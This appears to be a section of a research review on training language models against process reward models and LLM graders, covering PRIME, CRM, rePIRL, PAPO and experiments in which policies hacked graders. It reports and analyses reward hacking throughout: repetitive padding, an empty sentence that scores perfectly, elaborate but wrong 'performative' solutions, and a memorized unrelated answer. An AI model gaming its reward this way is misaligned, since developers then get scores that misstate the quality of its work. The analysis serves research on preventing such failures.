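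## Late 2024 to 2026: runs on step rewards in which accuracy kept rising

Between October 2024 and February 2026, four research groups trained language models on step rewards and reported higher accuracy without a collapse. Their results are the best evidence against DeepSeek's claim that using a PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking. But most of these runs also used reference answers, either in the policy's reward or to correct the grader during training, so they are weaker evidence about training on a PRM alone.

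### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed rewarding each step for progress, the change it makes to the chance of reaching the right answer. They measured that chance with a second model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from a given point. If the prover succeeds 40 percent of the time before a step and 60 percent after it, the step earns 0.2. A step that only restates the problem earns nothing because it leaves the chance unchanged.

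To avoid running the prover throughout training, they trained a grader to predict the prover's success rates. Each step then gets this credit:

**credit = answer reward + α · (prover's chance after the step − prover's chance before it)**

Here α is the weight of the progress reward. Unlike summed credit, this credit leaves out the progress of later steps, so extra steps can't raise the credit of earlier ones. Delta, which Gao and colleagues published in the same month, also uses differences between neighbouring scores, but subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous step's.

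Some earlier PRMs, including Wang and colleagues', rewarded each step with the chance of solving the problem from that step. When Setlur and colleagues tried this with strong provers, their policies learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover might solve a problem 95 percent of the time after a restatement, so each restatement would earn 0.95, while a real attempt at the next step might contain an error and earn less.

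Progress rewards need a suitable prover. If the prover can solve the problem from any point, or from none, every step earns about zero and only the answer reward is left. The policy can't act as its own prover, because the update would be the same as with the answer reward alone. Setlur and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that a prover helps most when its chance of success varies widely between the steps the policy might take, provided it doesn't rank those steps very differently from the policy. A prover weaker than the policy can therefore still help.

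They trained two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, which they had already fine-tuned on MATH. Accuracy rose by 11 percent for the smaller model and 15 percent for the larger. Both finished more than 7 percent ahead of runs with only an outcome reward, and learned about six times faster. (The paper's formulas define that outcome reward as an answer check, though its text uses the abbreviation for a trained outcome reward model.)

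The grader stayed fixed throughout. The policy surpassed the provers within a few updates, but the grader trained on the provers' success rates continued to help. A step grader therefore doesn't always have to be updated as the policy improves, at least when there is also an outcome reward.

### PRIME: retraining the grader on every batch

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, argued that training against a fixed reward model eventually leads to reward hacking, so the reward model should be retrained during the run. Collecting new step labels would be too expensive, so their method, PRIME, retrains the reward model using only a check of the final answer.

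The grader in PRIME is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy. It rewards every token:

**token reward = β · log[ π_grader(token) / π_ref(token) ]**

Here π_grader and π_ref are the probabilities that the grader and a fixed reference model give the token, based on the text before it, and β is a constant. A token that is twice as likely under the grader as under the reference model gets a reward of 0.69β, and one that is half as likely gets −0.69β. Training adjusts the grader so that the sum of these rewards over a response predicts whether the answer is right, which doesn't require labels for individual steps.

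For each update, the policy writes four responses per question and a program checks the answers. The grader scores the tokens, then trains on the same responses with the answer checks as labels. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the advantage combines the token rewards with the answer reward and uses the other responses to the same question as the baseline. If the policy finds filler that raises the scores of wrong solutions, the next batches will contain such solutions labelled as wrong, and the grader will learn to score them lower. This does not correct filler in correct solutions, but that filler does less harm.

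Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 examples, then trained it with PRIME on 150,000 questions, generating about 600,000 rollouts. Average accuracy rose by 15.1 or 16.7 percent over the fine-tuned model (the paper gives both figures). Compared with training on the answer reward alone, PRIME improved accuracy by 6.9 percent and learned 2.5 times faster. They concluded that updating the grader during the run was key. But they used the answer reward throughout, so the result doesn't show that an updated grader is safe without that reward.

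Two later groups reran PRIME as a baseline for their own methods: Zhang and colleagues, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *rePIRL*. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Policy and tests | Rerun by | Answer reward alone | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics benchmarks | Zhang and colleagues | 43.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, five mathematics benchmarks | Wu and colleagues | 31.7 | 29.9 |
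| Qwen3-4B-Base, five mathematics benchmarks | Wu and colleagues | 38.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, two coding benchmarks | Wu and colleagues | 24.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, two coding benchmarks | Wu and colleagues | 35.5 | 31.1 |

Neither group reported a collapse, but PRIME beat the answer reward by about one point at best and did worse in two of the five comparisons. Both groups were promoting competing methods and may not have tuned PRIME carefully. In the last row, PRIME left the policy below its starting accuracy of 34.0 percent. Wu and colleagues had trained the policy on mathematics first, and it may have lost some coding ability then, so the drop isn't clear evidence of reward hacking.

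PRIME's token rewards also seem to be poor judgements of individual steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes a mismatch between how this kind of grader is trained, on whole responses, and how it is used, to score partial ones. Zhang and colleagues trained such a grader, froze it, and used it to guide a search that kept the highest-scoring partial solutions. With 100 samples per problem, the search solved 52.6 percent of MATH500, compared with 60.7 percent when an outcome reward model guided it. Wu and colleagues argue that when the only label is right or wrong, PRIME merely distributes that label over the response. If so, its stability is less surprising, because its step rewards add little information to the answer reward.

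### Conditional Reward Modeling and the rivals that failed

The strongest result without an answer reward comes from Zhang and colleagues' Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). It gives each step a reward of log(1 − h), where h is the estimated chance that the solution first goes wrong at that step.

Suppose the three steps of a solution have h values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8. The probability that the whole solution is sound is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.17, and the probability that it first went wrong at the third step is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.68. The grader is trained on Wang and colleagues' labelled solutions. If a solution reached the right answer, training raises the probability that the whole solution is sound. Otherwise, training lowers that probability and raises the probability that the first error is at the labelled step.

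The grader beat majority voting only when its training included the labels for the first error. A grader trained without them picked a correct solution from 128 candidates on 38.2 percent of MATH500 problems, compared with 44.8 percent for majority voting. A grader trained with all the labels did so on 56.6 percent.

In runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zhang and colleagues compared CRM with two other graders built from the same data: an ordinary PRM, which scores each step separately, and PQM, which learns to rank the steps of a solution against each other. With the PRM and PQM, reward rose while accuracy fell. The training set had 57,000 problems. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, as in PURE, so it can't explain why CRM's run was stable.

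The paper plots the fall in MATH500 accuracy for the policies trained on the ordinary PRM and PQM, but describes it only as early and doesn't give the step at which it began. Averaged over six benchmarks, these policies scored 36.9 and 36.6 percent, about seven points below the policy trained on the answer reward alone and twelve below the one trained on CRM. Both scores may have been measured before the worst of the decline.

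The team measured repetition as the share of two-word or three-word sequences that duplicate others in the response, whichever was higher. This score came close to its maximum of 1 with both rivals. In one published response, the policy has to find the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence whose fourth and sixth terms add up to 18. It correctly works out that the fifth term is 9, makes a mistake in the last calculation (the answer is 81), and starts again. It then repeats "Let's solve the first 9 terms" until only fragments like "Let" and "Let9" are left. In another response, it correctly sets up a counting problem about the residents of a town, then repeats an unrelated instruction to find the values of a function.

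Both graders must have given positive scores, because Zhang and colleagues later took logarithms of them. For the ordinary PRM, positive scores recreate the incentive of October 2024, when every extra step added to the return. PQM has the further weakness that it learns only the order of the steps within a solution, so adding the same constant to all their scores wouldn't change how well it fits its training data. But when training adds up the scores, that constant becomes a bonus for every step.

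The team also tried replacing each score from the two rival graders with its logarithm, so that no step could earn more than zero. The policies still hacked the reward, this time by writing very short responses. This is likely because these graders give low scores to every step after an error. With logarithms, the policy is penalized for the same error again at each later step, so it loses less reward by stopping early than by continuing. CRM is designed to penalize only the first error.

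A third variant, which used CRM's own estimates but rewarded each step with 1 − h, is harder to explain. Because 1 − h is never negative, simply adding the rewards should favour long responses, as it did with the ordinary PRM, yet these responses also became very short. The policies trained on 1 − h and on the ordinary PRM's logarithms have identical accuracy scores on four of the six benchmarks. This is unlikely for two separately trained policies, so the figures may come from checkpoints near the start of training, or someone may have copied a row by mistake.

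CRM's lead over the answer reward, 48.5 percent to 43.7 on average, is also less certain than it looks. Nearly half of it comes from AIME 2024, where the CRM policy solved 13 of 30 problems and the answer-reward policy solved 9. Adding the answer reward to CRM lowered the number solved on that test from 13 to 10, even though average accuracy over all six benchmarks rose. The contrast with the failed runs is more convincing, because it appears in the training curves and doesn't depend on a few competition problems.

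### rePIRL and its 13.6 percent

Wu and colleagues trained their grader on examples of good solutions, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. They collected four solutions to each training problem from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each update trained the grader to give these examples a higher average score per token than the policy's failed attempts. They averaged the scores to guard against reward hacking.

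The grader's training gives the most weight to failed attempts that score highly relative to how likely the policy was to write them. This should make hacking harder, because the wrong solutions that the grader most overrates have a large influence on its next update. The training also adds the policy's correct solutions to the good examples. Leaving them out lowered average accuracy in mathematics from 33.5 to 31.7 percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the smaller of the two policies.

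In the main runs, the answer reward had a weight of 1 and the step reward a weight of 0.05 or 0.1. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.4 to 33.5 percent with both rewards, and to 31.7 percent with the answer reward alone. Most of that 1.8-point lead came from solving two more AIME problems. The lead shrank to 0.7 points when Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 random samples per problem. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the lead was 3.2 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 with sampling.

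They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without the answer reward and reported "a 13.6% improvement on Math-500", without saying whether they meant percentage points. The policy started at 46.0 percent, so it would have reached 59.6 percent if the gain is in points, or 52.3 percent if it is relative. Points are more likely, because the paper uses percent signs for differences in points elsewhere. Either result is below the 63.6 percent reached with the answer reward alone.

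The phrase "step rewards alone" applies only to the policy's reward, the one place where Wu and colleagues describe removing the answer. The standard rePIRL algorithm also uses answer checks to sort the policy's responses into good and bad examples for the grader, so the policy probably still benefited from the answers indirectly.

In another, cleaner experiment, they froze a trained grader and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH, with no answer reward. The policy improved substantially and performed about as well as one trained on the answer reward. However, to reduce reward hacking, they subtracted 1 point from any response that didn't match a required format. A rule like this could block empty replies such as the "Thank you." that PURE's policies learned to write, so the result doesn't show that the grader would have been safe by itself.

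### What the stable runs share

The table compares the runs on the features that could explain their stability.

| Run | Grader during training | Where reference answers entered the run | What discouraged hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress rewards | Fixed | Policy's reward | Idle steps earn about zero |
| PRIME | Retrained on every batch | Policy's reward and grader's labels | New labels correct overrated failures |
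| CRM alone | Fixed | Nowhere | No step earns more than zero, and the total estimates success |
| rePIRL without the answer reward | Retrained on every batch | Probably the grader's training | Overrated failures get more weight |
| rePIRL with a frozen grader | Fixed | Nowhere | Penalty for the wrong format |

Retraining the grader isn't essential to avoiding collapse, since three of these runs used a fixed one. Reference answers aren't essential during the run either, since two runs did without them, although both graders had been trained using answers beforehand. An upper limit on step rewards isn't enough to prevent collapse, because the logarithmic versions of the rival graders had one and still failed. In most of these runs, the designers changed the reward or the grader so that empty or failed steps would receive little reward. Ordinary step labels and summed credit don't ensure this.

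A more accurate grader may also help. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that a PRM from the Qwen team accepted 69 percent of the wrong steps in an error-detection test. After they trained it further on pairs of right and wrong steps, it accepted 47 percent of the wrong steps but rejected 13 percent of the correct ones, up from 4 percent. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the new version solved 42.5 percent of GSM8K, compared with 31.2 percent for one trained against the original. Agrawal and colleagues list no accuracy before training, so it isn't clear whether either policy improved. The policies' MATH-500 scores, 15.8 and 14.2 percent, are low even for models of this size.

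Independent confirmation is limited. Zhang and colleagues reran PRIME, as did Wu and colleagues, but neither group tested progress rewards. Wu and colleagues also didn't include CRM among their baselines, though it had appeared five months earlier.

The other weak point is the length of the runs. PURE's run on step scores alone looked healthy until step 270, after about 138,000 rollouts. PRIME's run was more than four times as long, so a late collapse is unlikely in that setup, which used answers both in the policy's reward and in training the grader. The main rePIRL runs passed twice through 7,000 mathematics problems with four responses each, so they sampled at most 56,000 rollouts in mathematics. Their reported scores come from the best checkpoint. CRM's batches were half the size of PURE's, so its run would have needed about 540 updates to reach the same number of rollouts. Neither Zhang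 and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues describe extending a run to look for a late collapse.

The clearest evidence on length for training without answers still comes from Gadetsky and colleagues, whose two stable runs sampled about 272,000 rollouts each. DeepSeek's R1-Zero-style run sampled more than five million, about eight times as many as even PRIME's run, so none of these results shows how a step grader would affect training of that length.

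## March 2026: near-perfect step scores with accuracy below 4 percent

Most of the stable runs relied on a reward or a grader that researchers had designed to resist hacking. In March 2026, a team based mainly at UC Berkeley instead trained a small policy against two public PRMs without modifying them. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that one PRM's average score climbed above 0.8 while the policy solved at most 3 to 4 percent of the problems. The other PRM's score reached its maximum of 1.0 while the policy solved none. These runs show that a policy can raise both scores without solving more problems, but they are weaker evidence of a collapse, because the policy could solve almost none of the problems before training.

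### Two public graders

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a newer version of the model that learned to pad its solutions in October 2024. The team trained it with GRPO, using the PRM score as the only reward. They trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a high-school math competition, and measured accuracy on the same problems.

Each response received one reward, which the team computed according to what each PRM had learned to estimate. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates, after every step, the chance that the solution will succeed, so its reward was the score of the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Qwen team's PRM, looks for the first error, so its reward was the lowest score in the response:

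- **Skywork: reward = r_n**
- **Qwen: reward = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_n)**

Neither formula adds up the step scores, so summation can't explain what followed.

With Skywork's PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and never exceeded 4 percent. If a score of 0.8 is read as an 80 percent chance that a response is correct, the PRM was overestimating the policy's success at least twentyfold by the end.

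Qwen's PRM was much better than PURE's at finding errors, but the policy still reached a perfect reward in fewer than 100 updates. The paper gives no batch size, so this figure can't be converted into rollouts. A separate search for token strings that inflate the scores of flawed solutions found them for Skywork's small PRM but not for Qwen's, so resistance to this attack didn't protect Qwen's PRM in training.

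### A sentence with nothing to mark wrong

The policy trained on Qwen's PRM eventually gave the same response every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no error for the PRM to detect. A real attempt is much more likely to include a low-scoring step. If each step in a fifteen-step solution has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a low score, all fifteen avoid one only 46 percent of the time. Minimum credit had favored empty replies in the PURE runs for the same reason.

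GRPO then makes this state hard to leave. Once every response in a group is the same sentence with the same reward, each advantage is zero, so the reward no longer changes the policy.

The team's tests on finished solutions help explain why the PRM accepted a response with no solution. They edited ProcessBench solutions or their questions and measured how much the reward changed. The table shows the average change for four of the eight kinds of edit.

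| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Qwen's PRM penalized contradictions heavily, but its scores hardly changed when the question was missing. The scores seem to depend on whether the text contains mistakes, and much less on whether it answers anything. A policy can therefore score well on such a PRM by not doing any mathematics.

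With Skywork's PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions, a pattern Tiwari and colleagues call "performative complexity". The paper doesn't include an example. The PRM's small penalty for an unfounded assumption fits this description, since a PRM that barely penalizes such assumptions can give high scores to long, confident and wrong arguments. But that penalty was measured on Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, and the policy trained on the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which may have different weaknesses.

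The tests are also rough. According to the paper's text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalizes solutions paired with an unrelated question, while Qwen's largely misses the mismatch. The averages in the appendix suggest the opposite, with a drop of 0.20 for Skywork's and 0.32 for Qwen's.

The paper concludes that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" and not verifiers of reasoning. This description fits Skywork's PRM better than Qwen's. In one test question, Jeff walks 3 miles to work, and the edit changes this to 8 miles while the solution still uses 3. The solution is just as fluent, yet edits of this kind reduce the score from Qwen's PRM by 0.85 on average. The problem with Qwen's PRM was instead that it did not penalize responses with no content.

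### Rewording the trained policy's solutions

The Skywork run does not show what the policy had learned. It might have been reasoning better, though not well enough to reach right answers, or it might have picked up a style that the PRM scores highly. To find out, the team took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which were not in its training data, and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. If the higher reward came from better reasoning, rewording should not reduce it.

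| Solutions scored by Skywork's PRM | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, a loss of 0.169, or 43 percent of the gain. The team attributes this part to style.

That is a large effect for a change of wording, given that rewording ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02. However, the paper reports no scores for reworded solutions from the starting policy, so the comparison lacks a control. If rewording also lowered those scores by 0.02, the trained policy's lead after rewording would be 0.472 − 0.226 = 0.246, and the share due to style would drop to 38 percent. The smaller PRM may well be more sensitive to wording than the larger one, which would make the share even lower.

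The other 57 percent is harder to interpret. The paper calls it the content component, but the test shows only that this part of the gain survived rewording. A reworded solution keeps its plan, errors and final answer, and the PRM may overrate any of them. For example, the policy may have learned to finish with a definite answer instead of trailing off. Because the reward is the score of the last step, this could raise it a great deal whether or not the answer is right, and rewording would not undo it. Hacking may therefore account for more than 43 percent of the gain.

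The test also doesn't rule out some real improvement. An AIME answer counts only if it is completely right, so a policy that used to make its first error at step two and now makes it at step six still scores zero. Checking for this would require marking the first error in solutions from before and after training.

### One problem is 3.3 points

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a peak of 3 to 4 percent corresponds to about one solved problem. A fall from there to zero means very little by itself. If the team graded one response per problem, a policy with a one-in-thirty chance of solving each problem would miss all thirty 36 percent of the time. The paper doesn't state how many responses the team graded per problem or whether the team repeated the runs.

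Accuracy that starts near zero also cannot fall far enough to count as a collapse. The Skywork run counts as divergence, but accuracy might have stayed flat under any reward because the problems were too hard for the model. The team did not train a comparison policy on the answer reward, which would have helped show whether the reward or the difficulty of the problems was responsible.

Such a comparison might also have gone badly, because the answer reward gives GRPO no learning signal when every response in a group is wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, describes a policy that was supposed to write multi-line code edits and almost never passed the check. Within half an hour its output went from fairly varied to nearly deterministic, and its responses eventually shrank to four tokens. A collapse into very short responses can therefore happen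 without a PRM when the policy starts with near-zero accuracy. In the run with Qwen's PRM, though, the perfect reward for the opening sentence is good evidence that the PRM was responsible, since a pass-or-fail reward would have stayed at zero.

Very hard problems also make a grader's mistakes more damaging. Agrawal and colleagues, whose work on wrongly accepted steps appeared in June 2026, give a formula for choosing among finished responses that applies here too. Suppose a grader accepts every right response and a fraction α of the wrong ones, and the policy is right with probability p. The share of accepted responses that are right is then:

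**p / (p + (1 − p) · α)**

If a grader accepts every correct response and 20 percent of wrong ones, and the policy solves 70 percent of the problems, 92 percent of the accepted responses are right. If the policy solves only 3 percent, 13 percent of the accepted responses are right, and training mostly reinforces wrong solutions. The same PRM could be fairly safe on problems the policy can often solve and useless on AIME, so hacking may develop more slowly elsewhere than it did in these runs.

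### The same small model on easier problems

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly, but Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) ran a similar one two months later in *VeriGate*. Both experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the score of Qwen's PRM alone. *VeriGate* used problems from MATH, which are much easier than AIME problems, and multiplied the step scores together instead of taking the lowest. It also trained the same model on the answer reward. The table gives accuracy in percent.

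| Benchmark | Answer reward alone | PRM alone |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.11 | 31.16 |
| MATH-500 | 39.80 | 14.20 |
| AMC | 15.10 | 3.61 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.29 | 5.04 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

*Reward Under Attack* tests accuracy only on AIME 2024, where both policies score zero, although they differ by 40 points on GSM8K. AIME 2024 is too hard to distinguish a badly damaged small model from a healthy one.

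*VeriGate* doesn't list the model's accuracy before training, but its other runs from the same starting point all ended between 49 and 72 percent on GSM8K, so the run that finished at 31 percent had almost certainly lost a lot of ability. A paper by Agrawal and colleagues, which shares two authors with *VeriGate*, lists identical figures on all six benchmarks for the policy trained on the original Qwen PRM, so the two results should count as one run. Even with Agrawal and colleagues' corrected PRM, the policy's GSM8K score stayed far below the 71 percent reached with the answer reward.

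A larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved almost as much of GSM8K after training on the PRM alone (92.00 percent) as after training on the answer reward (92.33 percent), and the gap on MATH-500 was similarly small. The reason may be the training method rather than the model's size. The team trained this model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, so the policy may have changed less.

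*VeriGate* includes another experiment relevant to the Skywork run, using 2,969 MATH problems on which the small model, after one pass of training on the answer reward, still got every sampled response wrong. On these problems the PRM reward rose quickly while accuracy stayed close to zero, much as in *Reward Under Attack*. Yet a policy trained on only these problems with the PRM reward solved 64.5 percent of GSM8K, compared with 49.4 percent for one trained on the same problems with the answer reward.

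A policy can therefore keep most of its ability while its PRM reward rises and its accuracy on very hard problems stays flat. The answer reward can do more harm than the PRM when the policy produces almost no right answers. The policy trained on Skywork's PRM may have diverged without collapsing. Results on an easier benchmark would have settled this, but the team reported accuracy only on AIME.

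The policy that wrote one opening sentence is a clearer case, since that sentence can't answer even an easy problem. The Qwen2.5-7B policy that ended up writing single steps in the rerun by Gadetsky and colleagues is a precedent in a stronger model. It had solved about 73 percent of MATH-500 at the last checkpoint before the hacking began.

### What the graders have in common

The same PRM can lead to quite different hacked text. Under *VeriGate*'s reward, the wrong responses that Qwen's PRM scored highly had more words and more steps than those it scored poorly. One high-scoring response, to a question about nested circles and squares, restates all the shapes, works through a series of neatly labelled steps, and gets the final ratio wrong (the correct answer is π/8). It looks more like the output that Tiwari and colleagues saw with Skywork's PRM than the single sentence they saw with Qwen's.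 The two experiments used different training problems and combined the scores differently, and either difference could explain the contrast.

A second PRM can help expose this kind of hacking. Agrawal, Liu and Huang scored responses from the policy trained on Qwen's PRM with both that PRM and the Math-Shepherd PRM. The average score was 0.51 with Qwen's PRM and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd, and only 1.7 percent of the responses were right. They also tested a policy trained with their own method, which uses the PRM only when every response in a group is wrong. Its two averages were much closer, at 0.20 and 0.14, but its accuracy was no better, at 1.6 percent, so agreement between two PRMs is not evidence that the answers are right.

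Later tests on finished solutions also found that PRMs have different weak points. For *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (June 2026) altered 4,687 solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged. Adding redundant steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth in 48 percent of cases, while the Math-Shepherd PRM was more sensitive to step order. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs with complementary strengths, which would probably block some of these exploits. It would not obviously block an error-free opening sentence unless at least one PRM gave a low score to a response with no solution.

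A stronger version of the March experiment would start with a policy that already solves about half of a large benchmark such as MATH-500, where one problem changes accuracy by 0.2 percentage points instead of 3.3. It would also include a matching run on the answer reward, several repeats of each run, and published curves for accuracy and response length. The rewording test would also cover the starting policy's solutions. *VeriGate* uses easier benchmarks and includes a comparison with the answer reward, and Gadetsky and colleagues report three repeats of each run, but neither group trained a policy on Skywork's PRM.

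## 2026: the same divergence when a general language model grades the reasoning

Most of the collapses described so far involved PRMs trained to score individual steps. A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to read a whole solution and grade it against a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. This grader needs no step labels and can write an analysis before scoring. Like DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, it gives one score per solution, so extra steps don't directly add reward. If PRMs fail because they are small, narrowly trained models, a more capable grader should prevent the collapses.

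Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, found the same divergence when a general language model graded the reasoning. Their policy's accuracy on olympiad problems fell to 2.4 percent while its reward approached the maximum. They call their grader a "rubric-based PRM", although it does not score individual steps.

### A grader that had the reference solution

The grader was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Its prompt contained the problem, a reference solution, the policy's response and a rubric adapted from DeepSeekMath-V2, with the same three scores (1, 0.5 and 0).

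Tan and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on 20,000 mathematics problems spread evenly over five levels of difficulty. Each update used 1,024 rollouts, eight for each of 128 problems, with no KL penalty. In the run that failed, the grader's score was the only reward. The table tracks accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad-level problems.

| Training steps | Rollouts by the end | Accuracy | Other changes |
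|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 300 | 307,000 | rises from 32.8 to 44.0 percent | none reported |
| 300 to about 600 | 614,000 | falls to 29.6 percent | responses grow much longer |
| the next 100 | 717,000 | falls to 2.4 percent | reward nears its maximum of 1.0 |

Tan and colleagues write that accuracy "stagnates" in the middle phase, but their figures imply a loss of more than 14 points. By the time of the crash, the policy was already doing worse than the untrained model. They measured accuracy every ten steps, so a developer with the same test problems could have stopped the run long before the crash.

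Divergence began after more than twice as many rollouts as in PURE's run on step scores alone. The reference solutions may have delayed it, though the two setups differ in too many ways to be sure. The late onset also weakens the evidence that runs which looked stable would have stayed stable. The two stable runs by Gadetsky and colleagues ended after about 272,000 rollouts, and this run also looked stable at that point.

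### The same vector problem every time

Late in the run, the average response on OlympiadBench was about 6,500 tokens long, close to the limit of 8,192. To find out what these long responses contained, Tan and colleagues used the policy from step 1000 to sample three responses to each of five problems.

One problem asks for all positive integers n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1. The answer is n = 1, and the untrained model and a policy trained on the answer reward each got it right in all three attempts. The collapsed policy started sensibly, setting up the divisibility condition and trying small values. After 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, it switched to the same unrelated exercise in all three responses. It set the dot product of the vectors (t, 1) and (1, −2) to zero, solved t − 2 = 0 and gave 2 as the final answer.

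The policy could still do some mathematics. It solved an easier number theory problem in all three attempts, though one response ran to 3,291 tokens, and it did about as well as the other models on two more easy problems. Some of the fall to 2.4 percent may come from responses that end by answering a different question, since answer checks are normally based on the final answer.

Tan and colleagues describe the vector exercise as a memorized template that the policy falls back on when it is stuck. The exercise is short, tidy and correct, which may have helped its score, but the rubric gives 0 to a response that does not address the problem, and the grader had a reference solution with a different answer. The paper does not list the scores for these responses, so it is hard to say why the grader rewarded the exercise.

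The grader's context window, the most text it can process at once, may partly explain the failure. It was 8,192 tokens, the same as the limit on responses, and it had to hold the instructions, the problem, the reference solution, the response and the grader's own analysis. A 6,500-token response left about 1,700 tokens for everything else, and a response near the limit could not fit with the other material. The paper does not explain how the training code handled such cases. If it cut off text or left no room for analysis, some of the failure was an engineering problem that a larger window would fix.

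### How one generous score spreads

Tan and colleagues suggest a feedback loop that begins when the grader gives some credit to a long, wrong response. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, and the grader gives the longest one 0.5 and the other seven 0. GRPO subtracts the average score, 0.0625, and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the long response an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4 each. The long response would have had the same advantage with a score of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

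The next batches contain more responses like the long one. An answer reward would have scored all eight responses 0, so the group would have had no effect on training.

The timing fits this account, since length rose before accuracy crashed. However, no experiment isolates the loop, and the account doesn't explain why the grader overrated long responses in the first place.

Checking the grader on ordinary responses gave little warning of this divergence. Three people applied the same rubric to 500 solutions that the untrained model had written to MATH-500 problems, without seeing the grader's scores. The grader agreed with the majority of them 91.2 percent of the time overall, and 94.6 percent of the time on the 332 solutions with the right final answer. These figures imply agreement of only about 85 percent on the 168 solutions with wrong answers, which matter most for reward hacking.

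The solutions were also much shorter than the ones the grader evaluated later. Even the longest quarter of those with right answers averaged 1,508 tokens.

### Comparing only the right answers

The remedy, Process-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), keeps the grader but limits what its scores can do. Each response gets two advantages, which are added together:

**total advantage = outcome advantage + process advantage**

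The outcome advantage comes from the answer reward and compares a response with its whole group, as in ordinary GRPO. The process advantage comes from the grader's score and compares a response only with others that reached the right answer. Wrong responses get a process advantage of zero, so training does not reward a wrong solution for getting a high score from the grader.

For example, suppose four of eight responses are right, and the grader gives those four scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The outcome advantage is 1 for each right response and −1 for each wrong one. The process advantage is about 0.58 for each of the three responses that scored 1 and −1.73 for the fourth. The totals are 1.58 for each of those three, −0.73 for the fourth and −1 for each wrong response. Training therefore discourages the right but sloppy response about three-quarters as strongly as a wrong one.

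This also addresses a weakness of the answer reward. As a policy improves, it more often gets every response in a group right, and the answer reward then has no effect. The share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 percent in the run trained on the answer reward alone, compared with about 44 percent under PAPO.

PAPO reached 51.3 percent on OlympiadBench, while the answer reward peaked at 46.3 percent and fell to 43.0 percent by step 1090. Multiplying the grader's score by the answer reward also prevented the collapse, since wrong answers get no reward that way either, but it reached only 46.7 percent. Across five model configurations and six benchmarks, PAPO did better in 28 of 30 comparisons.

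Tan and colleagues ran controls to check that the gain came from the grader's judgements. They replaced its scores with random numbers or with the length of the response and left the rest of the method unchanged. These runs have their own baselines, so the first two rows differ slightly from the figures above.

| Added to the answer reward | Best accuracy | Accuracy at step 1090 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.0 | 43.0 |
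| Grader's scores, right answers only | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Random scores with three levels, right answers only | 42.4 | 37.4 |
| Random scores with five levels, right answers only | 42.9 | 38.5 |
| Length, right answers only | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Length, all responses | 43.1 | 1.7 |

The random scores did harm, so PAPO's gain doesn't come merely from having an extra signal when every answer is right. Rewarding length among right answers helped only temporarily, which suggests that longer solutions account for part of PAPO's early lead.

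In the last row, rewarding length in every response, right or wrong, reduced accuracy to 1.7 percent, even though the policy also received an answer reward throughout. The policy trained on the grader alone ended with similar accuracy. This is consistent with the grader in effect rewarding length, although two runs can end near zero for different reasons.

Tan and colleagues never combined the answer reward with the grader's scores for all responses, which would have been a useful control. They did test a version that compared process scores across the whole group, and it reached 49.6 percent. But that version set the process score of every wrong answer to zero, so the grader still could not reward a wrong solution.

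A further experiment replaced the grader with the larger GPT-OSS-120B and gave it a five-level rubric, which raised PAPO's accuracy to 54.7 percent. Better grading helps when the task is to rank correct answers. But the experiment did not include a policy trained on the larger grader alone, so it doesn't show whether that grader would have prevented the collapse.

### Larger and stronger graders

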